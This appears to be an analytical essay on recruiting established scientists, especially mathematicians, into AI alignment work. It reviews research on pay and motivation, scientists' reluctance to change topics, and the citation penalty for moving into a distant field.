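*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that other mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about the danger for even five minutes. Someone replied that the people with the best strategic judgement had seen the problem early and joined first, so average judgement would fall as the field grew. Another person thought this mattered little if a few good strategists could direct many people with technical skill. The first person doubted that even the early members were good enough strategists for that. If that doubt is justified, hiring brilliant people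 to follow directions will produce a lot of skilful work on the wrong problems.

Mathematicians also need suitable problems. In the same discussion, one participant said many open problems in alignment theory were ill-defined or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed. Another mathematician had used AI models to generate open problems in eight research areas while writing a survey, and had just released the collection in the hope of attracting colleagues to the field.

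AI is also changing how much mathematical ability is worth. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. Resolution's founders thought that AI models still lacked the judgement to decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People acquire that judgement through long experience and close mentoring. An employer who agrees should give less weight to how fast a candidate solves problems and more to how well they choose them. Experience in alignment may help candidates choose well.

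### Whether better terms drive out dedicated people

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) promised much higher pay than nonprofits and universities usually offer, though less than leading AI companies give in shares. Generous pay should attract more able applicants, but it might also attract people who care less about the work. Economists have tested this in recruitment for public service jobs, where employers have the same worry.

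In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. They randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. Applicants sat tests of intelligence, personality, integrity and motivation for public service. The higher salary brought 26% more applications and raised the share of selected candidates who took the job by 35%. The applicants it attracted were on average more intelligent, had better work histories and were more motivated to work in public service.

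In the economists' model, people apply when the salary plus the value they put on public service is worth more than the other work they could get. Higher pay always attracts abler people. If ability and motivation are unrelated in the population, it also lowers applicants' average motivation, because people who care less now find the job worthwhile. But if abler people are sufficiently more motivated, average motivation rises. An alignment group therefore needs to know whether the best scientists care more or less about AI risk than others, which it can't learn from the Mexican result.

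*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) went further and measured how well the recruits did their jobs. In 2010 Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities in 48 districts. In some districts the posters emphasised serving the community, and in others a career in the civil service, with a path to becoming a nurse or doctor. No poster mentioned pay. After hiring, all recruits received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should reflect who applied rather than what they had been promised.

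The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented but on average less motivated to help others. The most talented applicants, however, were just as motivated to help as those in the other districts, and the selection panels mostly hired from among them. These recruits made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth in health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Ashraf told the American Economic Association that even slightly more talented workers can achieve far better results. The experiment can't separate the effect of talent from that of other qualities the career posters may have attracted, such as ambition.

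The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical alignment group. Suppose abler researchers have better outside offers, and nobody values working on alignment at more than $200,000 a year. The table shows how much a researcher must value the work in order to apply.

| Outside offer | Needed if the group pays $200,000 | Needed if the group pays $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
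| $350,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | Will not apply | $200,000 |

If the group pays $200,000, its ablest applicants have offers of $400,000, and if it pays $300,000, its ablest applicants have offers of $500,000. Both sets of applicants care as much as anyone does. A group that can identify the ablest applicants can therefore pay more to get abler recruits who are just as motivated. But if it raises pay and still hires people with offers of $350,000, or picks at random, it will get recruits who care less. At either salary, the ablest recruits are also the easiest to lose, because they only just prefer the job and would leave for a slightly better outside offer.

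Erika Deserranno's experiment in Uganda, published in 2019 as *Financial Incentives as Signals*, points the other way. A nonprofit was recruiting for a new job selling goods and promoting health, and Deserranno varied how much candidates expected to earn. According to Ashraf and colleagues' summary, expecting higher earnings discouraged prosocial candidates from applying. Deserranno's explanation was that people who knew little about the job took high pay as a sign that it did less for the community. This hurt the nonprofit, because its most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

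The results may differ because the jobs had different purposes. The Ugandan job was partly commercial, so candidates had reason to wonder what it was really for, while the Zambian posters described a government health service. An alignment job at a company that sells AI models is more like the Ugandan one. High pay might put off dedicated people at such a company but do no harm at a nonprofit whose purpose is obvious.

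These experiments show that better terms don't inevitably drive out dedicated people, and that how an employer selects from its applicants can matter as much as the terms. They are weaker evidence about whether researchers will persist. In Zambia, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training by 2019, so very few had left to climb the career ladder that attracted many of them. But that figure leaves out anyone who quit for another reason, and jobs with prospects were scarce in these communities, whereas a machine learning researcher can get another offer within weeks. The health workers' main tasks were also easy to count, unlike progress in alignment. And wanting to help people is a broader motive than wanting to solve one scientific problem, so a scientist with that motive could decide to work on malaria instead.

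### Leaving with what they have learned

An able recruit who doesn't care much about alignment may move to capabilities work and take along new knowledge and contacts. Colbourn accepted that this risk was significant. The damage depends on what the person could already do. A machine learning engineer could have done capabilities work anyway, so the field may have added little beyond some methods and introductions. But a pure mathematician who had never trained a model might leave with the skills that AI companies want, so the objection is strongest against recruiting brilliant people from distant fields.

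The objection that able recruits may achieve nothing in alignment is weaker if they were about to join an AI company anyway, as many mathematicians were in 2026. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* puts less weight on recruiting them to alignment than on dissuading them from joining the leading AI companies, and says that dissuading them would be much easier. On that view, even a mathematician who spends two years on alignment without achieving anything has at least not spent them making AI more capable.

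Defenders of hiring for ability can also reply that committed people take knowledge and contacts with them when they leave too, as the founders of Mechanize did when they left Epoch AI. Committed people may take more than other recruits, since colleagues trust them and tell them more. If they are half as likely to leave for capabilities work but each one who leaves does twice as much damage, the expected loss is the same.

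A group can reduce the risk by teaching recruits in stages. Colbourn suggested starting with a two-week retreat and offering longer contracts only to people who had become engaged with the problem. The group would then have some evidence of recruits' interest before teaching them much that a capabilities team could use.

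## How hard it is to redirect established scientists

A group that recruits able outsiders relies on established scientists to change topic when offered money and a good problem, but many won't. Agenda stickiness is scientists' tendency to keep their research topics when money or events favour other topics. The most direct estimate of the cost of overcoming it comes from the economist Kyle Myers, who studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

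### Putting a price on a change of topic

The NIH funds projects that scientists propose on topics of their own choosing, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as treating opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to test how willing scientists are to change direction. Some scientists could apply with a small extension of their current work, while others would have to take up something new. If changing direction were no harder than continuing current work, both groups would be equally likely to apply. Because the calls also offered different amounts of money, Myers could estimate how much extra funding makes up for a poorer fit between a call's topic and a scientist's current work.

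To measure fit, Myers compared the text of each call with the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The algorithm gives each topic in a text a weight of λ × √(1/*f*), where λ rises with how often the topic appears in that text and *f* is how common the topic is in the whole literature. It then multiplies the two texts' weights for each topic and adds up the results. A shared topic contributes in proportion to 1/*f*, so one that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much. The score can understate fit when a scientist could easily apply a familiar method to a disease they have never written about, because their papers and the call would have few words in common.

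Myers then modelled the decision to apply. About 140,000 scientists could have responded to the calls, which gave some 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. In the model, the chance of applying depends on the fit, the money, how many rivals the scientist expects and other features of the call. Expected rivals matter because a large sum attracts more applicants, which makes it worth less to each. If one more unit of fit raises the chance of applying by *a*, and one more unit of money raises it by *b*, then a scientist needs *a*/*b* more units of money to accept one unit less fit.

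Fit mattered far more than money. Being in the top 1% for fit had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). In Myers's robustness checks, after allowing for competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in fit raised the chance of applying about three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money.

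Myers's main estimate is that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so doubling both would be enough. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. In the same species, testing a dengue vaccine would be close to that work, and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average next project. Getting the scientist to choose the HIV project over the dengue one would take the fourfold increase, although most people probably wouldn't consider it a change of career. Moving the scientist into alignment would be a far bigger change than any Myers studied.

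The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also includes a dollar figure of an extra $1 million a year for the same one-standard-deviation change. Over four years that would come to $4 million. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) said a scientist would expect roughly that much in return for changing their work by 30%. The published article's abstract has no dollar figure, only the finding that a small change takes a substantial amount of funding.

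These sums are research budgets, which pay for staff, animals and equipment. They are not comparable with the $5 million that Greg Colbourn proposed paying individual mathematicians, because scientists can't keep grant money as personal income. A much smaller sum might be enough to redirect a scientist if it were offered as salary. The estimates are also averages over a very large group, and an alignment team that needs five people can look for the five who are easiest to redirect.

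The estimated price may also be too high because of how the NIH chose topics for its targeted calls. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these calls to fund areas where the NIH had no active grants. If scientists had avoided those areas because they seemed unpromising, part of the price was for working on an unattractive topic and would have been necessary even if changing direction were easy. Congress also influenced the choice of topics, and its requests may have favoured diseases where research looked promising, which would lower the estimate.

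Awards under the NIH's targeted calls were only about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area, nowhere near four times as large. With so small an increase, the calls mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to what the NIH wanted.

### What happens when the grant ends

Myers measured how winning a targeted grant changed scientists' later work by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. The grants typically lasted four years, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. Many winners therefore seem to have returned to their earlier interests at about the time the money ran out, which is a poor result for a field that wants people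 to stay.

Myers's assessment of whether the grants paid for good work changed between versions of the paper. In the working paper, Myers concluded that directed and undirected research had "quite similar" costs and benefits. The published article is more favourable to directed research, and suggests that its extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists go after targeted grants. In one comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 16%, compared with 8% for an open grant. With full controls for the applicants and their projects, both figures were about 7%. None of the differences between the two kinds of grant was statistically significant, and journal impact is a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that any advantage came from who applied. An alignment funder might similarly find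 that a well-advertised call attracts strong researchers who do useful work for four years and then leave.

Hiring a scientist may have a more lasting effect than giving them a grant. A professor who wins a grant keeps their laboratory, students and university post, and can return to an old topic without asking anyone. A professor who resigns to join an alignment group gives most of that up and would find it harder to go back, though fewer scientists would agree to resign than to accept a grant.

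### When events favour a new topic

Particle physicists recently had good reason to change topic without anyone paying them to. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that started up in 2010, found nothing that existing theory had not already predicted. New instruments were also opening up research on black holes and on dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) examined how 2,195 of these physicists responded. The study sorted the vocabulary of 186,162 abstracts into research areas, then compared how each physicist divided their attention among these areas in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019.

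Gautheron measures change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the share of attention a physicist gives each topic. Someone who went from 60% neutrinos and 40% dark matter to 30% and 70% would score 0.3, because 30% of their attention had moved. Half of the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40, and much larger changes were rare. Attention to dark matter still doubled, mainly because physicists moved from neighbouring areas. One physicist who had started out studying neutrinos from exploding stars kept much of the same expertise when they moved to looking for neutrinos and gamma rays that dark matter might give off.

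Physicists tended to make the moves that required them to learn least. Gautheron estimated how difficult each move was from the moves physicists made, and found a correlation of 0.96 between that difficulty and the amount of new vocabulary a physicist would need. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates started from an assumption that already linked difficulty to vocabulary. Gautheron needed a starting assumption because many different sets of difficulties could explain the same moves.

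Physicists with many close collaborators changed their research less than others, while those whose collaborators covered an unusually wide range of areas, compared with their own range, changed it more. Help from collaborators also mattered more for moves between areas that few people combine, and most scientists considering alignment would be making such a move. Gautheron measured these networks before the moves, though a physicist who was already bored could have sought out collaborators from more varied areas. Social capital (the expertise a physicist can draw on through collaborators), main research area, breadth of expertise and job stability together explained only 15% of the variation in how much physicists changed their research, so an employer could learn little from these factors about any one applicant.

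The 2,195 physicists come from a January 2024 version of the study, which also reported that those with a stable affiliation changed their topics less. A later version, with 2,094 physicists, found no clear effect of stable affiliation after accounting for career length. Gautheron's findings about collaborators held in both versions. Both include only people who published at least five papers in the field in each period, so they measure how scientists change topics within a field and exclude everyone who left it.

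Thomas Gieryn, who studied astronomers, described this kind of gradual change in 1978. As Gautheron recounts, Gieryn observed that scientists usually work on several problems at once and can add, replace or drop one while continuing with the rest. They have reason to keep most of them, because each comes with skills, resources and colleagues that took years to acquire. Small changes can still add up to a large one over a career. Gautheron also describes a study of 103,246 physicists over 26 years, which found that most had moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area.

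An alignment group can't wait a whole career for a scientist to change fields, but it could start by offering them one alignment problem to work on alongside their existing ones. That would be a smaller and less frightening change than a new job. However, the scientist could then have a long contribution span while doing very little alignment work.

### Scientists who move without being asked

Professors at KU Leuven, a large Belgian university, entered new fields fairly often. Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022), in *Off the Beaten Path*, followed 734 of them in science, engineering and biomedicine from 1992 to 2001. They counted an entry only if a professor published in an unfamiliar field and did so again in a later year, which excluded people who tried a subject only once. By this measure, 66% entered at least one new field. Only 9.2% changed their main field, so most of those who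 entered a new field were adding to their existing work.

This is consistent with Myers, because a scientist who follows their own results can choose the easiest move, while a funder with a particular problem in mind is asking for one specific move, which may be hard. The share of scientists who have ever changed topic is therefore weak evidence of how many would change to alignment.

Some of the professors made what Kelchtermans and colleagues call long jumps, into fields unusually far from their main one. These are the better comparison for recruits to alignment. About a fifth of those who entered a new field made a long jump, or 14% of all the professors. Publishing a lot predicted entering new fields but not making long jumps. Professors whose earlier papers had been cited more than usual for their discipline were no more likely to enter a new field, but when they did, they were more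 likely to make a long jump. That is mildly encouraging for recruiting the most able scientists from distant subjects. However, the result is fragile, because it held when the analysis allowed for different trends in each discipline but disappeared in a simpler check that allowed for a common trend. It also doesn't show how good the professors' work was after they moved.

Two findings bear on whether a scientist who has often changed fields will soon do so again, and neither is much reason to reject such an applicant. At Leuven, professors who had published in more fields were less likely to enter another. Gautheron found that physicists with broad expertise were more likely to drop one of their areas. Both results could be partly arithmetic, since someone who has worked in many fields has fewer left to enter and more to abandon.

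The Leuven study also tested whether funding with no conditions on topic leads scientists to explore new fields. The university gave grants of €475,000 to €1,625,000 for four or five years. In the raw figures, about one in four funded researchers entered new fields, compared with one in five of the rest. But funded professors were already more productive and had more collaborators. To account for these differences, Kelchtermans and colleagues used the number of grants won by others in the same discipline, which is related to a professor's own chance of a grant but shouldn't otherwise affect their choice of topic. They found no sign that funding led professors into new fields. Funding did seem to encourage moves into more distant fields among those who moved, but not after the study allowed for trends within each discipline.

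### Why scientists keep their topics

Skills and equipment are the most obvious reason established scientists are hard to redirect. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a specialist who changes subject gives up a lead that took years of training to build. Scientists also enjoy some problems more than others, as Scott Stern's evidence on their willingness to accept lower pay suggests. Career rewards can discourage a move too. A junior scientist who spends two years learning a new subject may have too few papers to get tenure, and referees and hiring committees in the old field may not value the new work. Myers's price covers all of these obstacles together, but a funder needs to know which one it faces, because each calls for a different remedy.

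What scientists do after a grant ends can help show why they were reluctant to change topics. Suppose one scientist would need $400,000 to learn a new subject and equip a laboratory for it. Another already has the skills but dislikes the topic, and would want an extra $100,000 a year to work on it. A four-year grant worth $400,000 to each of them would persuade both to switch. In the fifth year, the first scientist has no further costs to cover and may as well stay, while the second still wants another $100,000. Myers's grant winners behaved more like the second scientist, which suggests that the cost of learning was not the main obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they still had their old skills and equipment to return to. The NIH also seldom repeated its targeted calls, so the next grant may have been easier to win on the old topic.

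If skills are the obstacle, a funder can introduce the newcomer to people who already know the subject and pay for the time it takes to learn it. Myers knew of no major funder that offered grants just to let a scientist change focus, and funders nearly always expected papers. Such a grant would do less for a machine learning researcher moving into alignment, who already has most of the skills and can use the same computers, than for an experimental biologist, who would have to start almost from nothing.

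A group that hires people who dislike the work has to keep paying them a premium, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, because a single payment won't change their tastes. It would usually do better to look for people who already like the problem, or to let recruits choose a version of it that suits them. A geometer who finds most alignment work tedious might still enjoy studying the geometry of what a neural network learns.

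Security should help scientists change fields when career rewards are the obstacle. Kelchtermans and colleagues found that full professors were more likely to enter new fields than assistant professors with equally long careers, though this result too weakened when they allowed for trends within disciplines. They also describe a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who compared winners of the Fields Medal with mathematicians of similar ability who had not won. The winners began to explore unfamiliar topics and published less. Nobody had paid them to change subject, so the most likely explanation is that they could now be unproductive for a while without harming their careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's large, long-term funding also seems to have encouraged promising biomedical scientists to try new lines of research. An alignment group can offer some security through a five-year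 contract that doesn't require results in the first year.

The people already in a field can also be an obstacle. Kelchtermans and colleagues cite research by Pierre Azoulay and others which found that after leading life scientists died unexpectedly, outsiders became more likely to enter their fields and succeed there. Those outsiders could presumably have done the work earlier. A young field such as alignment has had less time to acquire powerful gatekeepers, but a small circle of people advise its funders and choose its fellows, and a scientist who disagrees with them might reasonably decide not to move into the field.

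Research has not settled how much each cause matters. *Research topic choice*, a literature review by Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), lists the types and effects of costs that impede switching topics as a gap in research. It also notes a discrepancy between the motives scientists report and the choices they make. A physicist asked why they won't move to alignment may therefore give an honest but wrong answer. It would be more informative to remove one obstacle at a time, for example by offering a paid sabbatical with an experienced collaborator, and see who accepts.

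### Settling in a new field

A scientist who is hard to move into a field may also be hard to move out once settled there. In Gautheron's study, dark matter specialists had about half the odds of entering another area compared with otherwise similar physicists. They had chosen dark matter before it boomed, and the boom gave them more reason to concentrate on it. Physicists who worked on colliders changed their topics 24% less than the others did, probably because the accelerator they depended on had secured them decades of work. If alignment offered recruits similarly secure work, their tendency to stay in one field would help to keep them.

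Researchers' skills will do less to keep them in alignment than in dark matter research, because alignment skills are just as useful in capabilities work. A machine learning researcher who can easily move into alignment can leave just as easily. Skills learned in alignment might stop that person from leaving for biology, but most alignment employers don't worry about that.

Recruits could be more likely to stay if they develop a taste for the new field's problems and their careers benefit from working on them. A recruit who has come to prefer alignment problems will want extra pay to leave them, just as Myers's scientists wanted extra money to leave theirs. A reputation in alignment is worth most to someone who stays, though the large AI companies also hire people because of it. The preference and the reputation both take time to develop, and Myers's grant winners had gone back to their old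 problems within about five years. An employer could check whether recruits still publish regularly on their old problems, since those who do can more easily return to them.

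## How well ability carries over to an unfamiliar field

Researchers in Poznań followed 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years and found that early output reliably predicted later output, according to Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026). But most scientists stay fairly close to their original subject, where they keep the same knowledge, collaborators and readers, so the finding doesn't show what happens when someone gives those up. Employers who want the ablest scientists, whatever they worked on before, are assuming that a strong researcher stays strong after changing subject.

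*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. The further researchers moved from their own earlier work, the less likely their new work was to become highly cited. The study measured the new work's influence but not whether the researchers stayed in the new field.

### Measuring the distance

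Hill and colleagues counted how often a paper cites each journal and how often everything its author published in the previous three years cites each one. The paper's pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of these two lists of counts. To get the cosine similarity, you multiply the two counts for each journal, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

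Suppose a physicist's papers from the last three years cite one physics journal 40 times and another 30 times. Their new paper cites the first physics journal 12 times and a machine learning journal 16 times. Only the first physics journal appears in both lists, so the dot product is 40 × 12 = 480. The lengths are √(40² + 30²) = 50 and √(12² + 16²) = 20. The similarity is 480/(50 × 20) = 0.48, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The pivot size would be 1 if the new paper cited only the machine learning journal, and 0 if it cited only the two physics journals in the same proportions as before.

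Scores for 2020 papers on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. A researcher who already studied coronaviruses in camels scored 0.18, and one who had worked on vaccines for HIV and influenza scored 0.51. Someone who had mostly modelled urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. That score probably exaggerates how much the person had to learn, because the measure is based on what researchers cite and can miss a method that carries over. They had worked on self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely, and the same mathematics can describe burglaries and infections.

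The measure of pivot size also works poorly for computer science, because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences and the databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A machine learning researcher who cites the latest papers from the same conference as before will therefore seem to have pivoted. Hill and colleagues tested 153 fields and found ten in which larger pivots were not associated with lower impact. The three largest of those ten were small branches of computing. In the bigger branches of computer science, larger pivots were associated with lower impact, as in most fields.

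### How much impact falls

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. A straight line fitted to papers from 2010 gives a hit rate of about 9% at a pivot size of 0 and about 2% at a pivot size of 1. Scientists who switched to another of 22 broad fields raised their average pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7, which corresponds to a drop of roughly 40% in the chance of a hit. That is probably the best single estimate for a biologist or physicist moving into alignment. A machine learning researcher would usually make a smaller pivot.

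The hit rates cover only published work. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest. Counting unpublished preprints as failures would reduce a hit rate of 2% to a little under 1.5%.

Weaker researchers might change direction more often, which would make pivoting look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the loss for a full pivot from 0 to 1 was 7.5 percentage points when they compared papers across all researchers and 4.1 points when they compared only papers by the same researcher. Nearly half of the apparent penalty came from differences between people. An employer who already has a good idea of an applicant's ability should expect a loss closer to 4.1 points.

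Some of the remaining loss may come from reputation, because readers in a new field might overlook a good paper by someone they have never heard of. That wouldn't matter much to an alignment group if the work was useful to its own staff. The loss fell by about another quarter, to 3.1 points, when the comparison was between papers by the same person in the same journal, which have similar audiences. Reputation could explain this drop, but so could quality, since weaker papers tend to end up in weaker journals.

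The penalty also mostly measures how people do soon after a move, because the score covers only the previous three years. If a recruit stays in alignment, their recent papers will eventually all be on alignment, and new ones will count as small pivots. The main results therefore don't show how long a newcomer takes to catch up.

### Senior and productive researchers

Seniority doesn't seem to reduce the penalty for moving to a new field. Among researchers who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points for those one to three years into their careers, 3.7 points for those four to nine years in, and 3.1 points for those with ten years or more. The penalty was smaller for more experienced researchers, but the differences are within the margin of error. A much larger comparison, which did not hold output constant or compare each person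 with themselves, found slightly larger penalties for older scientists.

The penalty also appeared at different levels of productivity, and for work with and without grants. Large teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact overall, but their papers also lost impact with distance. Pairing a newcomer with experienced alignment researchers could still be worthwhile, since a team can have more impact overall even if it loses as much with distance as anyone else.

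### Moves that outside events prompted

Comparing each scientist's own papers can still mislead, because the reason for a move may also affect the quality of the work. A scientist may change direction because their ideas have run out, and would have written weaker papers wherever they went. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which gave scientists another reason to move. They identified researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction, excluding the paper's own authors. They compared these researchers with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate.

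After a paper was retracted, researchers who had cited it at least twice raised their average pivot size by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the move caused the whole fall, an increase of 0.1 in pivot size lowers the hit rate by about 1.9 points. That seems too large, since it is more than four times the 0.4 points implied by comparing papers by the same person. A retraction may also lower researchers' hit rate directly, for example by making part of what they know worthless, in which case the 1.9 points overstates the effect of moving.

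A smaller test in psychology adds to this suspicion. A large project tried to reproduce 100 findings from 2008, and 64 failed. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those papers moved slightly, by 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 points. If the move caused the whole drop, a full pivot would lower the hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, which may partly explain the impossible figure, but the failed replications may also have harmed these researchers' work in other ways. In both tests, scientists had lost something they relied on, whereas a recruit to alignment usually leaves a field that is still sound because the new one attracts them.

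COVID-19 was an attraction of that kind. It reached all of science at once, leaving no unaffected control group, so Hill and colleagues compared researchers' COVID-19 papers with their other work from 2020. The papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so they estimated impact from how often each journal's earlier papers had become hits. Larger pivots went with lower impact among COVID-19 papers too, even after allowing for differences between individuals, team size, new collaborators and funding. But the pattern was less consistent, appearing in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers and 89.5% for other papers that year. Some fields had as few as twenty COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise. A difference would also be expected if experience matters less when a problem is very new, which would be good news for newcomers to the newest alignment problems.

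### Objections to the pivot penalty

*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public evaluation arranged by The Unjournal, praised the data and breadth of an earlier version of the paper but questioned its use of journals instead of fields. In the published supplement, Hill and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the analysis with 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, and they still find a penalty. However, databases often assign field labels badly.

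The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain the result, since early citation counts will undervalue an outsider's work if researchers in a new field take years to appreciate it. But the penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, so recognition would have to take more than a decade to account for it. Another suggestion, that journals' preferences have changed, is harder to dismiss. The penalty has grown over time in 88% of fields, possibly in part because journals have become less welcoming to outsiders.

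The evaluator's remaining concern was that the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the evaluator asking whether governments and universities should encourage scientists to take up "important but remote questions". A penalty for the scientist doesn't settle that question, because a funder could reasonably pay ten scientists to move into alignment, expecting each to have less influence than before, if an ordinary result in alignment were worth more than a celebrated one in their old subjects.

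### What citations leave out

Citations are a doubtful measure of what an alignment group wants from a recruit. An experiment showing that a popular safety method fails might save a company a year of work but attract few citations, particularly if the company keeps it private. A benchmark that companies widely use to advertise new models could attract thousands of citations without making any model safer.

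Another way to judge a paper is by whether it changed what later scientists built on. Researchers call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it drew on. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in topic switching was associated with a 39% higher chance that a paper was disruptive, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the research. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) looked at 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Those who ranged most widely across fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were early in theirs, though they published fewer papers a year.

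The disruption measure may overstate how disruptive outsiders' work is. If a physicist writes an alignment paper that builds on ten physics papers, alignment researchers who find it useful will cite it but probably not the physics papers, which they haven't read. The paper will then count as disruptive even if it changed nobody's mind about anything important. An unfamiliar reference list can therefore lead to both low citations and a high disruption score.

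*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* covered only 3,420 physicists, all with at least 50 papers. The most productive tenth switched topics less often than average during about their first twelve years, and more often later in their careers. This finding is sometimes attributed to Yang's study. Physicists with the most citations per paper switched less often at every stage. These results are weak support for recruiting older scientists. The study counted a switch whenever two consecutive papers belonged to different topics, so a professor who alternated between two long-running projects would count as a frequent switcher without ever entering a new field. Productive senior physicists may also switch more because they run large groups with several projects.

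Some research skill seems to carry over to a new topic. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama (2025) surveyed 270 life scientists about how they had divided their time during their doctorates and postdoctoral work, and followed their publications for 15 years after the doctorate. Those who had spent more time exploring a topic by trial and error before settling on a line of research later produced more novel work, and this difference lasted for more than ten years after they changed topic. Spending too long on a first topic was associated with less novel work. Mattsson and Shibayama conclude that exploration teaches creative skills that are useful on any topic. But all of these scientists stayed in the life sciences, and students who were already more inventive may have been keener to explore.

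### Changing subject before a research career begins

If the pivot penalty came only from giving up an established career, people without one should not face it. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to change subject from their last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the words researchers in each use in their abstracts.

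An average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, after allowing for grades, test scores and other differences. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. The penalty shows that committees expected less of these applicants, though they may have been wrong. A recommender who worked in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but this was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a letter from such a recommender reassures committees about an applicant's commitment as well as their ability.

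Once enrolled, students who had made an average-sized change of subject graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than the others at any given time. That figure doesn't distinguish students who took longer from those who never finished, or show who stayed in the subject afterwards. But the students who had changed subject published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were about as likely to be in the top fifth of their year by either measure.

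The newcomers' equal publication record is more encouraging for outsiders than the evidence on established scientists. The several years of teaching and supervision in a doctorate may have been enough to make up for their lack of background. But the committees had already turned away the applicants they thought weakest, so those who enrolled may have had other strengths that compensated. Xiang and colleagues think the true penalties after enrolment are probably larger than their estimates. They also counted the 28% of students whom they couldn't find in a publication database as having published nothing, and if some of those students did publish, the error could hide a real difference.

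### Why some outsiders do very well

Outsiders sometimes do better than the people already in a field. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist had died. The number of papers by outsiders, people who had never worked with that scientist, rose by about 8% relative to similar areas whose leader was still alive. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

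This is compatible with a pivot penalty because the two studies make different comparisons. Hill's team compared researchers' work far from their usual subject with work closer to it, while Azoulay's team compared what outsiders contributed with what a field would otherwise have had. Suppose that 5% of insiders' papers are hits, and that moving to a new field cuts a researcher's hit rate by 40%. An exceptional outsider would fall from 15% to 9%, and an ordinary one from 5% to 3%. If nine ordinary outsiders enter for every exceptional one, and all write the same number of papers, the outsiders' average hit rate is 3.6%. The average outsider does worse than the insiders, but the exceptional outsider still has nearly twice the insiders' rate.

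The outsiders in Azoulay's study also chose which field to enter, and those who saw no use for their skills there could stay out. An employer who recruits famous scientists by offering money has less reason to expect their skills to fit the new field.

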